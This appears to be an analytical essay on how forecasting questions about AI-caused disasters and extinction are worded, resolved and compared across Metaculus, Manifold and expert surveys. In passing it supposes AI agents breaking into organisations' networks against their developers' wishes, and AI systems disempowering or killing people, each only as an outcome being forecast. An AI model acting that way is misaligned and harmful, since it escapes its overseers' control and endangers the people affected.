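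| 5,000 Americans | Insurers' AI systems deny care and patients die over time | Does not count |
| 5,000 Americans | Studies or journalists attribute thousands of extra suicides to AI | Counts |
| 5,000 Americans | Someone puts a coding agent in charge of a nuclear reactor, which melts down | Developer probably not responsible, unless the agent suggested it |
| Domestic dispute | A private delusion involving the chatbot ends in a death | No |
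| 100 "agentic" deaths | Medical AI makes fatal errors | No, because humans currently take the blame |

The Manifold author's answer about the bomb applies a but-for test, which can conflict with the same author's exclusion of AI that people use only as a research assistant. If terrorists planned an attack themselves around a bomb that a chatbot had invented, the question would seem to resolve Yes under the but-for test but No under the exclusion. Traders have to guess which rule the author would follow.

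Traders seem to take the author's views into account. One commented that a qualifying incident "already has" happened, and another thought the CrowdStrike outage might be one. But in October 2025 the market probability of an incident "in 2025 or earlier" was only 8%, down from 15% in Manifold's April figures. Traders evidently thought the author was unlikely to accept either claim.

For borderline cases, the author first planned to resolve a year N/A if it had contested incidents and no clear ones. A trader objected that this would cancel the profits of people who had bought and sold shares along the way, and asked for a percentage instead. The author replied that he would try to reach a definite Yes or No, and might otherwise resolve at 50%. The choice affects the price. Suppose that, after a disaster with a 10% chance, the author would rule Yes in 60% of cases, No in 20%, and be unable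 to decide in the other 20%. If undecided cases resolve N/A, traders get their mana back in 2% of all futures, and the fair price is

0.06 / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 6.1%

If undecided cases resolve at 50%, it is 0.06 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 7%.

An author's clarification can also leave traders less certain than before. On 22 January 2026 the market on 5,000 American deaths gained two notes. One excludes processes that slowly accumulate casualties, such as insurers' denials of care, while under the other the deaths need not come from a discrete event. The author, Nuño Sempere, had written only that the insurance case didn't meet his "subjective threshold", perhaps because it wasn't discrete enough. Manifold uses AI to summarise such comments, and the summary turned his tentative remark about insurers into a rule about every gradual process.

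Sometimes a question's author hasn't decided what counts. When a trader on Manifold asked scrooge mcduck whether a pandemic would count if a virology laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen, he replied that he didn't know yet. He would be less inclined to count it if the staff had made an obvious blunder or the laboratory had a poor safety record, and more inclined if the AI's work explained how infectious and deadly the virus was. So the same virus might count if it escaped from a careful laboratory but not from a careless one. scrooge mcduck later called it "shameful" for a market maker to leave such big ambiguities, particularly as he considered synthetic plagues a massive risk. Yudkowsky raised much the same question about the Manifold market on the death of 5% of humanity. He wrote that a pandemic built with AI seemed the most likely way for it to resolve Yes, and asked whether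 it would "even count".

Question authors may also have money or mana at stake. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* recounts how one author bought Yes shares in his first market, and traders feared that he would resolve it Yes regardless of the facts. Manifold's team assured them that it would correct a false resolution. The $1 billion market avoids this problem because its author promises not to bet on it.

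Extinction markets have no such safeguard. Manifold's market on which organisation would be responsible for wiping out humanity has careful rules for copied and self-improved systems. For example, if another AI built the system that killed everyone, responsibility goes to whoever made the last human-designed system in the chain. Establishing that would require the development records of several companies, and no one would be left to read them. On Manifold's market about AI deaths before a "gigadeath" event, Rob Bensinger commented that very few people expect the site to exist after AI has killed a billion people. The second factor in the formula above is then close to zero however large the first one is, so the price is a poor measure of the danger.

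### Platform staff

Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus. According to the Metaculus guide, they treat the criteria much like a legal contract and keep to a reasonable reading of the text. The writer's intent matters less than on Manifold, where the creator of the domestic-dispute market admitted that his phrase about the "primary cause" was ambiguous and then explained what he had meant. Metaculus staff can also clarify an open question, but they try to avoid changes of meaning that would hurt the scores of people who have already answered.

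Staff can decline to answer a question in two ways. They resolve it as *Ambiguous* if the facts are too uncertain, for example if investigators never find out whether an AI system designed a virus. They *annul* it if the question is unclear even though the facts are known, for example if everyone agrees about what an AI did but "resulting principally" allows two reasonable readings. Forecasters receive no score in either case, so they need only consider disasters for which staff would give an answer.

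The guide also acknowledges that a high burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No. But-for clauses have this problem because someone has to show what would have happened without AI. A forecaster who is sure that AI will contribute to a disaster should still lower the probability of Yes to allow for missing evidence.

Staff and authors can reach opposite answers about the same accident. The $1 billion market's author would count an accident caused by people failing to monitor an AI system, while Metaculus' malfunction questions exclude such negligence, as *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* notes. Poor monitoring probably plays a part in many accidents, so the Metaculus rule should lower the forecast considerably. Yet in October 2025 the forecast was 80% on Metaculus for such an event before 2032, and 71% on Manifold for one by the end of 2030. The extra year explains some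 of the gap, but many Metaculus forecasters probably either hadn't considered the exclusion or didn't expect staff to enforce it.

Only a few Metaculus questions on smaller AI harms have resolved, and they were easy to resolve. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. It resolved No on 15 January 2025, when the community gave it a 1% chance. The Metaculus question on cyberattacks using language models was no harder to resolve, so neither result shows how staff would handle a disputed case.

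A better example of a strict reading comes from LEAP, whose organisers resolve their own survey's questions. In Wave 9 they asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because both models had already been released.

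The ruling fits the wording, which specifies the initial release. But a panellist who predicted that Washington would soon cut off access to a frontier model would so far have lost on the question, despite being right about what the government would do. On a looser reading, an event that the median expert thought might take until 2030 could have happened within 48 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders on real-money markets have coined the word "rulescuck" for someone who loses an otherwise prescient bet on a technicality.

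### Panels, councils and polls

Organisers can instead hand the decision to people who know the subject. The panel that would stand in for Joe Carlsmith in McCaslin and colleagues' question is one example, though it would judge whether an AI system fits a definition. Metaculus has a more formal version called a *resolution council*, a person or group named in advance in the question's criteria, whose decision settles the question. Metaculus reserves councils for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, and it may replace a member who is unavailable.

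A council of experts suits causal disputes because no record shows what would have happened without AI, and experts can at least weigh the evidence. They can also accept a case that the question's writer didn't anticipate. The disadvantage is that forecasters must predict the opinions of the council's members, and perhaps of their unknown replacements in 2100.

The people who decide whether AI was the cause may have little time to examine the evidence. In 2019 Parallel, a company running forecasting projects, planned a council that would meet roughly every quarter. Members would sign a public pledge, attend the meeting and vote, but they would not have to give reasons. Parallel expected them to spend about an hour evaluating each batch of questions and two hours settling all those that were due, plus some overhead. That might be enough time to decide whether a program had passed a test, but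 it would be very little for working out why a power grid had failed. Without written reasons, forecasters also could not learn how the council would treat the next case.

The number of judges affects the price as well. Suppose 60% of qualified experts would say that AI caused a certain disaster, and the organisers pick judges at random. A single judge says Yes 60% of the time. With three judges and a majority vote, the chance is

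0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

With 101 judges it is about 98%. For a disaster with a 10% chance, the forecast would therefore be 6% with one judge, 6.5% with three and 9.8% with 101, although the experts' opinions are the same throughout. (This applies only if the 60% reflects disagreement among experts. If they all agree but nobody can yet tell which way the evidence will point, extra judges make no difference.)

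A question can also be settled by a poll after the deadline, which is in effect a very large panel. Manifold's market on what experts in 2100 will think of the AI risk in 2023 is an example. The organiser has to find the experts, and forecasters have to predict who will count as one. Hindsight may also distort the result, because the poll takes place only if humanity survives, and people who survive a danger unharmed may conclude that it was never very great, even if they were lucky.

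Language models could also judge whether AI caused a disaster. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves questions, and covers more varied subjects than earlier systems built on recurring data such as weather and share prices. Organisers could run an automated resolver on invented disasters before a question opened and publish the results. Forecasters would learn more from these than from a council's unexplained vote. The resolver would still depend on what investigators had published, and many people would presumably object to an AI ruling on whether AI was to blame.

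### Reports that blame AI

The remaining approach is to wait for an official body or a newspaper to name the cause. Manifold's market on whether AI will be blamed for 1,000 deaths uses this method but leaves borderline cases to the good-faith judgement of its author and the site's moderators. A forecaster has to predict whether anyone will investigate, whether the findings will be public and how any report will describe the AI's role.

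That market resolves No on 1 January 2036 if no report exists by then. Investigations of major accidents often take a year or more, so a report on a disaster in autumn 2035 might easily come too late. Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, on 500 deaths by 2028, requires that AI "is determined to be the direct cause" but does not specify who must determine it.

Some rules require evidence that only the company has. To apply the exclusion in Manifold's market on rogue AI, a resolver needs to know whether the operators could have predicted the system's actions. The proof would probably be in internal emails and test results, which might become public only through a lawsuit.

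Reports can also blame AI wrongly, which raises the forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that AI really causes, and a report would blame AI for it 60% of the time. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a disaster with some other cause, which a report would wrongly blame on AI 5% of the time. Ignoring the small chance that both happen, the forecast is

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 7%

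One of the seven points then comes from disasters that AI didn't cause.

### Rulings on recent incidents

In 2026 AI agents entered the systems of real organisations, but there is no known ruling on whether this counts under any of these questions. The nearest match is Manifold's market on a loss-of-control incident in 2026, which stood at 25% on 9 May, before that summer's incidents. Its author accepts incident databases, regulatory filings, court documents, financial disclosures and major news outlets as evidence. An agent that broke into a company's network against its developer's wishes would seem to meet the definition of lost control. Proving more than $100 million of damage by 31 December would be harder, because companies often don't publish what a break-in cost them.

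No known ruling covers AI-assisted military strikes either. The market on blame could count a strike carried out under orders, but armed forces have good reason to keep the details of their targeting secret, so it would be hard to establish from any report what the AI did.

Deaths linked to chatbots apparently led to one amendment, to the market on domestic disputes. That market already excluded an earlier death because no dispute was involved. On 14 December 2025, after a trader raised what seems to have been a real case involving a mother and son, the market's author added that one person must have objected to the other's use of the chatbot or tried to limit it. He would count the death as caused by a chatbot and resolve the market Yes if evidence emerged that the mother had done so.

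## Can forecasts from different platforms be compared?

Journalists and AI researchers often list many people's forecasts under the label *p(doom)*, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Forecasts on Metaculus, on Manifold and in expert surveys do come with a written question, so readers can work out how much of the difference between two forecasts comes from the wording. The rest may come from who answered, when they answered, or how the organisers combined the answers.

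### The main questions side by side

Most people who forecast human extinction on Metaculus do so on one old question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which asks about extinction from any cause and has drawn about 1,700 forecasters. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* has only five traders. Its text is nearly identical to that of the Metaculus question of the same name, so the two are useful to compare even though few people have forecast on them.

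In the table, misuse means AI-enabled harm. Where a row has two forecasts, they are from different groups.

| Question | Threshold | Deadline | Causal clause | Misuse counts? | Disempowerment counts? | Forecast and date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamay, Metaculus | Population falls 10% in five years | 2100 | None | Yes | No | 35%, October 2025 | 413 |
| Metaculus, AI failure-mode, given such a fall | Same | 2100 | Principal cause | Unsettled | No | 25%, June 2026 | 468 |
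| Metaculus, deeper fall, given an AI catastrophe | Population falls 95% in 25 years | 2100 | Principal cause | Unsettled | No | 30%, June 2026 | 329 |
| lbiii, Metaculus | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | But-for, within one year | Yes | No | 2%, October 2025 | 76 |
| jzima, Metaculus | Extinction | 2100 | None | Yes | No | 1%, November 2025 | About 1,700 |
| will_aldred, Metaculus | Extinction | Five years after AGI | None | Yes | No | 2%, October 2025 | 142 |
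| Metaculus, AI malfunction | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 2032 | Unexpected behaviour | No | No | 80%, October 2025 | At least 135 |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2030 | Direct result of AI's decisions or output | In part | No | 71%, October 2025 | – |
| Manifold, 5% of humanity | More than 5% die within three months | 2030 | "AI causes", undefined | Unsettled | No | 5%, undated | 7 |
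| Metaculus, administrative disempowerment | One of five tests in one country | 2030 | AI systems "responsible" | Yes | In part | 7.9%, January 2025 | 16 |
| Manifold, administrative disempowerment | Same | 2030 | Same | Yes | In part | 34%, December 2025 | 5 |
| LEAP experts | 10% of people die in five years | 2100 | "Directly caused" or "AI-related" | Probably yes | No | 5%, June 2026 | 277 in an earlier wave |
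| 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | AI "will cause" | Unsettled | No | 3% and 0.38%, October 2022 | About 30 and 88 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, concerned group and sceptics | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | AI causes it | Unsettled | No | 20% and 0.12%, May 2023 | 11 and 11 |
| AI Impacts, general version | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | "Future AI advances" | Unsettled | Yes | 10%, December 2024 | 1,489 across three versions |

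Almost no two rows differ in only one column. For example, lbiii's 2% and AI Impacts' 10% come from different groups of people answering questions with different outcomes, deadlines and causal clauses, so a reader can't tell which of these differences made the second number five times as high.

### Four steps for comparing two forecasts

1. Check whether the events are nested. Try to imagine a future in which the narrower event happens and the wider one does not. If that is impossible, they are nested.
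2. Write down the inequality that must hold. For a narrow event N and a wide event W, P(N) ≤ P(W). If some futures contain N without W, then P(N) ≤ P(W) + P(N without W).
3. Match the deadlines, converting both forecasts to a yearly risk if they differ.
4. Bound what the wording leaves open. If the events are nested, P(N) / P(W) is the chance that the wide event, once it happens, includes the narrow one. Then ask whether anyone could reasonably believe that number.

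If the inequality fails, no one could consistently hold both forecasts, so the conflict must come from different crowds, different dates or carelessness. If it holds, the forecasts might still be incompatible in practice, so the last step matters.

The steps work well on two forecasts for 2100, because both questions use a five-year window and neither requires a particular cause. The forecast on Tamay's question is 35%, while the LEAP experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause is 10%. Tamay's event is narrower, because births can offset deaths in its population count but not in LEAP's death toll. Tamay's question should therefore have the lower forecast, but its forecast is 3.5 times as high.

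No reading of the criteria can explain that. The eight months between the two forecasts might explain a little, but most of the difference seems to come from the two groups disagreeing about how dangerous the century is. Their forecasts do overlap. In August 2025, the middle half of forecasts on Tamay's question ran from 10% to 60%, so about a quarter of the Metaculus forecasters were at or below the LEAP median.

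The same two groups look much closer on the chance of a catastrophe due to AI. The LEAP experts put it at 5%, and the Metaculus medians imply about 8.8% (0.35 × 0.25). But comparing only these figures would miss most of the disagreement, because the Metaculus crowd gives a much higher chance of catastrophe overall and attributes a smaller share of it to AI than the LEAP experts, who attribute half.

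Forecasts with different deadlines need the third step. The Manifold market on AI killing more than 5% of humanity within three months has a deadline of 2030 and a price of 5%. Spread evenly, Metaculus' 8.8% by 2100 is about 0.12% a year, or 0.6% over five years, which is about an eighth of Manifold's price. But Metaculus forecasters expect an AI catastrophe, if one happens, to come early. In early 2025 their median date was between 2035 and 2037, and they considered 2027 to 2030 the most likely years. If half of the 8.8% falls within about a decade, the risk over five years is roughly 2%, and Manifold's price is only two or three times as high. Manifold's threshold is lower, which should raise its price, but its three-month window excludes slower disasters. The market has seven traders, so the rest of the gap may be weak evidence of anyone's considered view.

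### From 13.2% to 6.6% to 2%

In early 2025 an analysis on the forum LessWrong multiplied two Metaculus medians, a 33% chance that the population would fall by 10% and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause. The result was a 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Forecasters also gave a 50% chance that such a catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%, so

0.33 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 6.6%

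On lbiii's question, the forecast for AI reducing the population below 5,000 was only 2%. This doesn't necessarily mean that Metaculus had published two different probabilities of AI wiping out humanity.

The thresholds are very far apart. A 95% loss would leave 400 million people, which is 80,000 times the other threshold of 5,000 survivors.

lbiii's event looks like the narrower one, but the windows need checking. The series' creator, in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, defines near-extinction as a loss of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25. A population could shrink to 5,000 over a longer period. However, fewer than 75 years remain before 2100, so the whole fall would fit into three periods of 25 years. In at least one of them, the population would have to shrink to

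(5,000 / 8,000,000,000)^(1/3) ≈ 0.9%

of its size at the start of the period, or less. That is a loss of over 99%, so any fall to 5,000 by 2100 includes a 95% loss within 25 years. (If the 25 years must begin with the first deaths, a slow start followed by a sudden collapse could still slip through.)

The causal clauses leave a larger hole. lbiii's but-for test counts a virus that terrorists could not have made without a chatbot, while a resolver might decide that such a virus did not result "principally" from AI. The inequality is therefore

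P(fewer than 5,000) ≤ P(95% loss, AI the principal cause) + P(fewer than 5,000, AI necessary but secondary)

With the early 2025 figures, 2% is well below 6.6% even if the last term is zero. If it is zero, someone who held both forecasts would think that 30% of AI catastrophes that kill 95% of people go on to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which is a sensible opinion.

The forecasts have moved a lot since then.

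| Date | 10% fall | AI share | 95% loss, given an AI catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 30% | 35% | 68% | 7.1% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 22% | 2.2% |
| October 2025 | 35% | 27% | 30% | 2.8% |
| June 2026 | 35% (from October 2025) | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

Most of the drop comes from the chance of a 95% loss, which Metaculus forecasters put at 68% in October 2024 and 22% in August 2025. The median forecast on lbiii's question rose from 1% in January 2025 to 2% in October. A person who became less worried that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone should have lowered both forecasts. But the number of people answering lbiii's question rose from 44 to 76 over those months, so newcomers could have raised the median without anyone becoming more worried.

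The 2% forecast still satisfies the inequality, but by a much smaller margin. Dividing 2% by 2.6% gives 76%, so about three-quarters of AI catastrophes that kill 95% of people would have to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. On a related Metaculus question, 44 forecasters gave a median probability of 22% that humans would die out within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. That question requires literal extinction and covers every cause, including nuclear wars that would leave many survivors in the southern hemisphere. An AI that was hunting people down might well leave fewer. Even so, 76% and 22% are hard to reconcile, and the 2% and 2.6% forecasts are less consistent with each other now than when they looked further apart.

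### Why multiplied medians mislead

All these products treat the medians as if they described one person's beliefs. Suppose three forecasters answer the first two questions:

| Forecaster | Chance of catastrophe | AI share | Chance of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a nuclear war | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Worries about several dangers | 35% | 40% | 14% |
| Worries only about AI | 5% | 80% | 4% |

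The medians of the first two columns are 35% and 40%, and their product is 14%, but the median chance of an AI catastrophe is 4%. If the person who expects a nuclear war has no interest in AI and skips the question about AI's share, the median of the remaining two answers is 60%. The product then rises to 21%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Something similar could easily happen on Metaculus, where people choose which questions to answer. In June 2026, the question on AI's share had 468 forecasters and the question on a 95% loss had 329. People who think an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible may not forecast how bad one would be.

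Sceptics who do answer the conditional question have too much influence on the combined forecast. For example, one forecaster might give AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 90% chance that such a catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity, while a sceptic gives 1% and 10%. Multiplying each person's two forecasts gives 18% and 0.1%, which average about 9%. Averaging each question separately gives 10.5% and 50%, and multiplying those gives about 5.3%. The sceptic's opinion about a disaster he doesn't expect lowers the total by almost half. To combine the answers properly, Metaculus would have to multiply each person's forecasts before aggregating them.

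A study by McCaslin and colleagues shows the effect on a small scale, using the same seven superforecasters throughout. The forecasters estimated the probability of 16 scenarios and the chance of AI-caused near-extinction in each. The researchers averaged the two sets of answers separately and then combined the averages, which gave 0.94%. In an earlier survey, eight superforecasters' direct answers had averaged 0.25%. Two of the seven had since raised their estimates, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had not changed theirs. Adding those increases to the earlier total gives an average of at most about 0.8% for the seven. The remaining difference probably comes from combining averages.

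Using means instead of medians would not remove the problem, and it changes which forecasts seem to conflict. In autumn 2024 the mean on Metaculus was 40.2% for AI's share and 60% for a 95% loss. The mean for a 10% fall, in an older reading of Tamay's question, was 34.9%. Multiplying the three gives 8.4% for an AI catastrophe that kills 95% of humanity, and leaving out the 60% gives 14% for one that kills at least a tenth. But the mean for fewer than 5,000 survivors, a narrower event than either, was 19.1% in January 2025. The medians showed no such conflict. The means don't prove a contradiction either, since a product of means can be far too low when the same people give high probabilities on every question.

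### The same words on two platforms

If different crowds answered identical questions, it would be easier to tell whether forecasts differ because of the definition or because of the crowd. McCaslin and colleagues made this possible by posting several of their study's questions on both Metaculus and Manifold, "only slightly edited", according to the text on Manifold.

| Crowd | Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 |
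|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, median | 7.9% (16 people) | 2% (76) |
| Manifold, price | 34% (5) | Roughly 5% to 17%, implied (2) |
| Study's superforecasters, mean | 16% (8) | 0.25% (8) |
| Study's experts, mean | 37% (5) | 16.8% (11) |

In administrative disempowerment, AI systems freeze people's assets, stop them from voting or restrict them in similar ways. The highest forecast for this is almost five times the lowest, and none of that difference should come from the definition.

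Such small groups are very weak evidence, though. On Metaculus, the middle half of the 16 forecasts ran from 3% to 23%. If five people were picked at random from a larger crowd with that spread, their median would be above 23% about one time in ten. But a Manifold price isn't a median, and if it mostly reflects the last person to trade, the chance of a figure above 23% is one in four. The Manifold market had seen only about Ṁ65 of trading, so one person with a modest balance could have moved the price almost anywhere.

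The readings are also 11 months apart. By December 2025 there was less time left for anything to happen before 2030, which should have lowered the price, but AI systems had also become more capable, which may have raised it. Comparing the two readings can't separate these effects from the difference between the crowds.

People can read identical text and still have different events in mind. A trader on Manifold objected that the five tests were far from what most people would call "administrative disempowerment", and said the phrase sounded more like an AI taking over a national government through blackmail, wealth or force. Someone who read only the title might bet on that kind of takeover, which is much less likely than what the full text requires. Under the full text, blocking a tenth of a country's population from part of the internet for three months is enough.

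For the question about 5,000 survivors, Manifold's conditional market offers a rough equivalent to the Metaculus forecast. Its price for near-extinction is 34% if administrative disempowerment happens by 2030 and 8% if it doesn't. Weighting these by Manifold's own price for disempowerment gives

0.34 × 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.08 ≈ 17%

The prices tied to deep-learning revenue imply a probability of at most 13%, so the estimates from Manifold's market differ by more than Metaculus' entire forecast of 2%. Extinction markets also can't pay winners, which is one reason scrooge mcduck thinks they trade "more like opinion polls".

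When McCaslin and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters about the same outcome in the same words, the experts' mean forecast was 67 times the superforecasters'. Lowering the threshold from near-extinction to the death of 10% of humanity raised forecasts in the 2022 tournament by a factor of only four to six. The choice of forecasters can therefore matter much more than the choice of threshold. But the researchers recruited people who already disagreed. Every superforecaster had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1%, while every expert had put it above 1%, and all but one at 5% or more. Random samples of experts and superforecasters would probably differ by less than a factor of 67.

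The superforecasters gave near-extinction an eighth of the probability that Metaculus did but gave disempowerment twice the probability, so they weren't simply more optimistic. The gap on disempowerment is probably partly because the study's figure is a mean and Metaculus' is a median. The superforecasters also answered in 2023, when more time was left before 2030.

### Do Metaculus forecasts contradict each other?

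*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports differing estimates of risk from Metaculus. The site's busiest extinction question gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100, while the *Ragnarök* series implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Giving more weight to forecasters with good track records reduced the second figure to 3.66%. Answers to a further question, on how the risk from AGI depends on its arrival date, ranged from 9.3% to 50%.

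A reader replied that these were different questions. By then the forecast was 0.5% for extinction and 3.5% for the death of 95% of people. These forecasts would be consistent if a disaster that killed 95% of people had a 14% chance of killing the rest.

The reply is right about the logic. Extinction would also count as a 95% loss, so it should be less probable than a 95% loss, and this inequality holds for every pair of numbers in the post. The inequality also holds for the question about AGI if "existential risk" has its usual meaning, which includes futures where people survive in a permanently ruined world.

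The fourth step divides the original 0.3% by 12.16%, which gives 2.5%, so 39 out of 40 such disasters would have to leave survivors in 2100. Forecasters on Metaculus have since given a 22% chance that humanity would go extinct within 20 years of its population falling below 400 million. If that figure is right, the extinction forecast should have been about 2.7%, nine times the published one. With the weighted 3.66% in place of 12.16%, it should have been 0.8%, and the reply's 3.5% gives about the same result. The unweighted forecasts therefore conflicted badly in practice, although they broke no rule of probability, while those in the reply roughly agreed.

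More recent figures agree even more closely. The table multiplies each cause's share of catastrophes by the chance that a catastrophe from that cause reduces the population by 95%. It uses the latest medians and leaves out nanotechnology and natural pandemics.

| Cause | Share of catastrophes | Chance of a 95% loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Biotechnology | 22.8% | 8% | 1.8% |
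| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 23.9% | 4.9% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Sum | | | 15.4% |

Multiplying the sum by the 35% chance of any catastrophe gives a 5.4% chance of a 95% loss, and multiplying that by 22% gives a 1.2% chance of extinction, close to the 1% forecast on jzima's question. Part of the match is luck, because the calculation has all the faults of multiplied medians and almost a third of the result depends on the roughly 30 people who answered the Metaculus question about "other risks". Still, these forecasts don't clearly contradict each other.

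Forecasts on Metaculus have broken the inequality. In early 2025, will_aldred's question on extinction within five years of AGI was at 7%, while lbiii's question was at 2%. If humanity is extinct, fewer than 5,000 people are left, so the first forecast should have been lower than the second unless AI would have had little to do with most of those extinctions. Dates can't explain the difference, because hardly anyone on the site expects AGI after 2095. By October 2025, will_aldred's question had fallen to 2%, which matched lbiii's but was still one percentage point above jzima's question, which covers any extinction this century and was at 1%.

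The post also quotes several reasons to distrust the numbers, including that forecasters have no real incentive to do well on these questions and get almost no feedback. Linch, a commenter, suspected that one of their own comments had moved the community's estimates by about 10%. Some users have joked that forecasters should give the lowest possible chance of extinction, since nobody will be around to lose points if they are wrong. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one user assumed a 6% chance that Metaculus exists in 2100, a 1% chance that the forecaster is alive and a 15% chance that they still care, which means the points would matter about one time in ten thousand. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh such a small incentive, so deliberately low forecasts probably matter less than the fact that different people answer each question.

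If forecasts violate an inequality that should hold between them, at least one is wrong, but the violation doesn't show which. The post relies on personal estimates instead, putting the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 50% from AI and 1% from an engineered pandemic. These estimates are consistent with each other, but they would also be consistent if the AI figure were 0.5%, so their consistency doesn't show that they are accurate.
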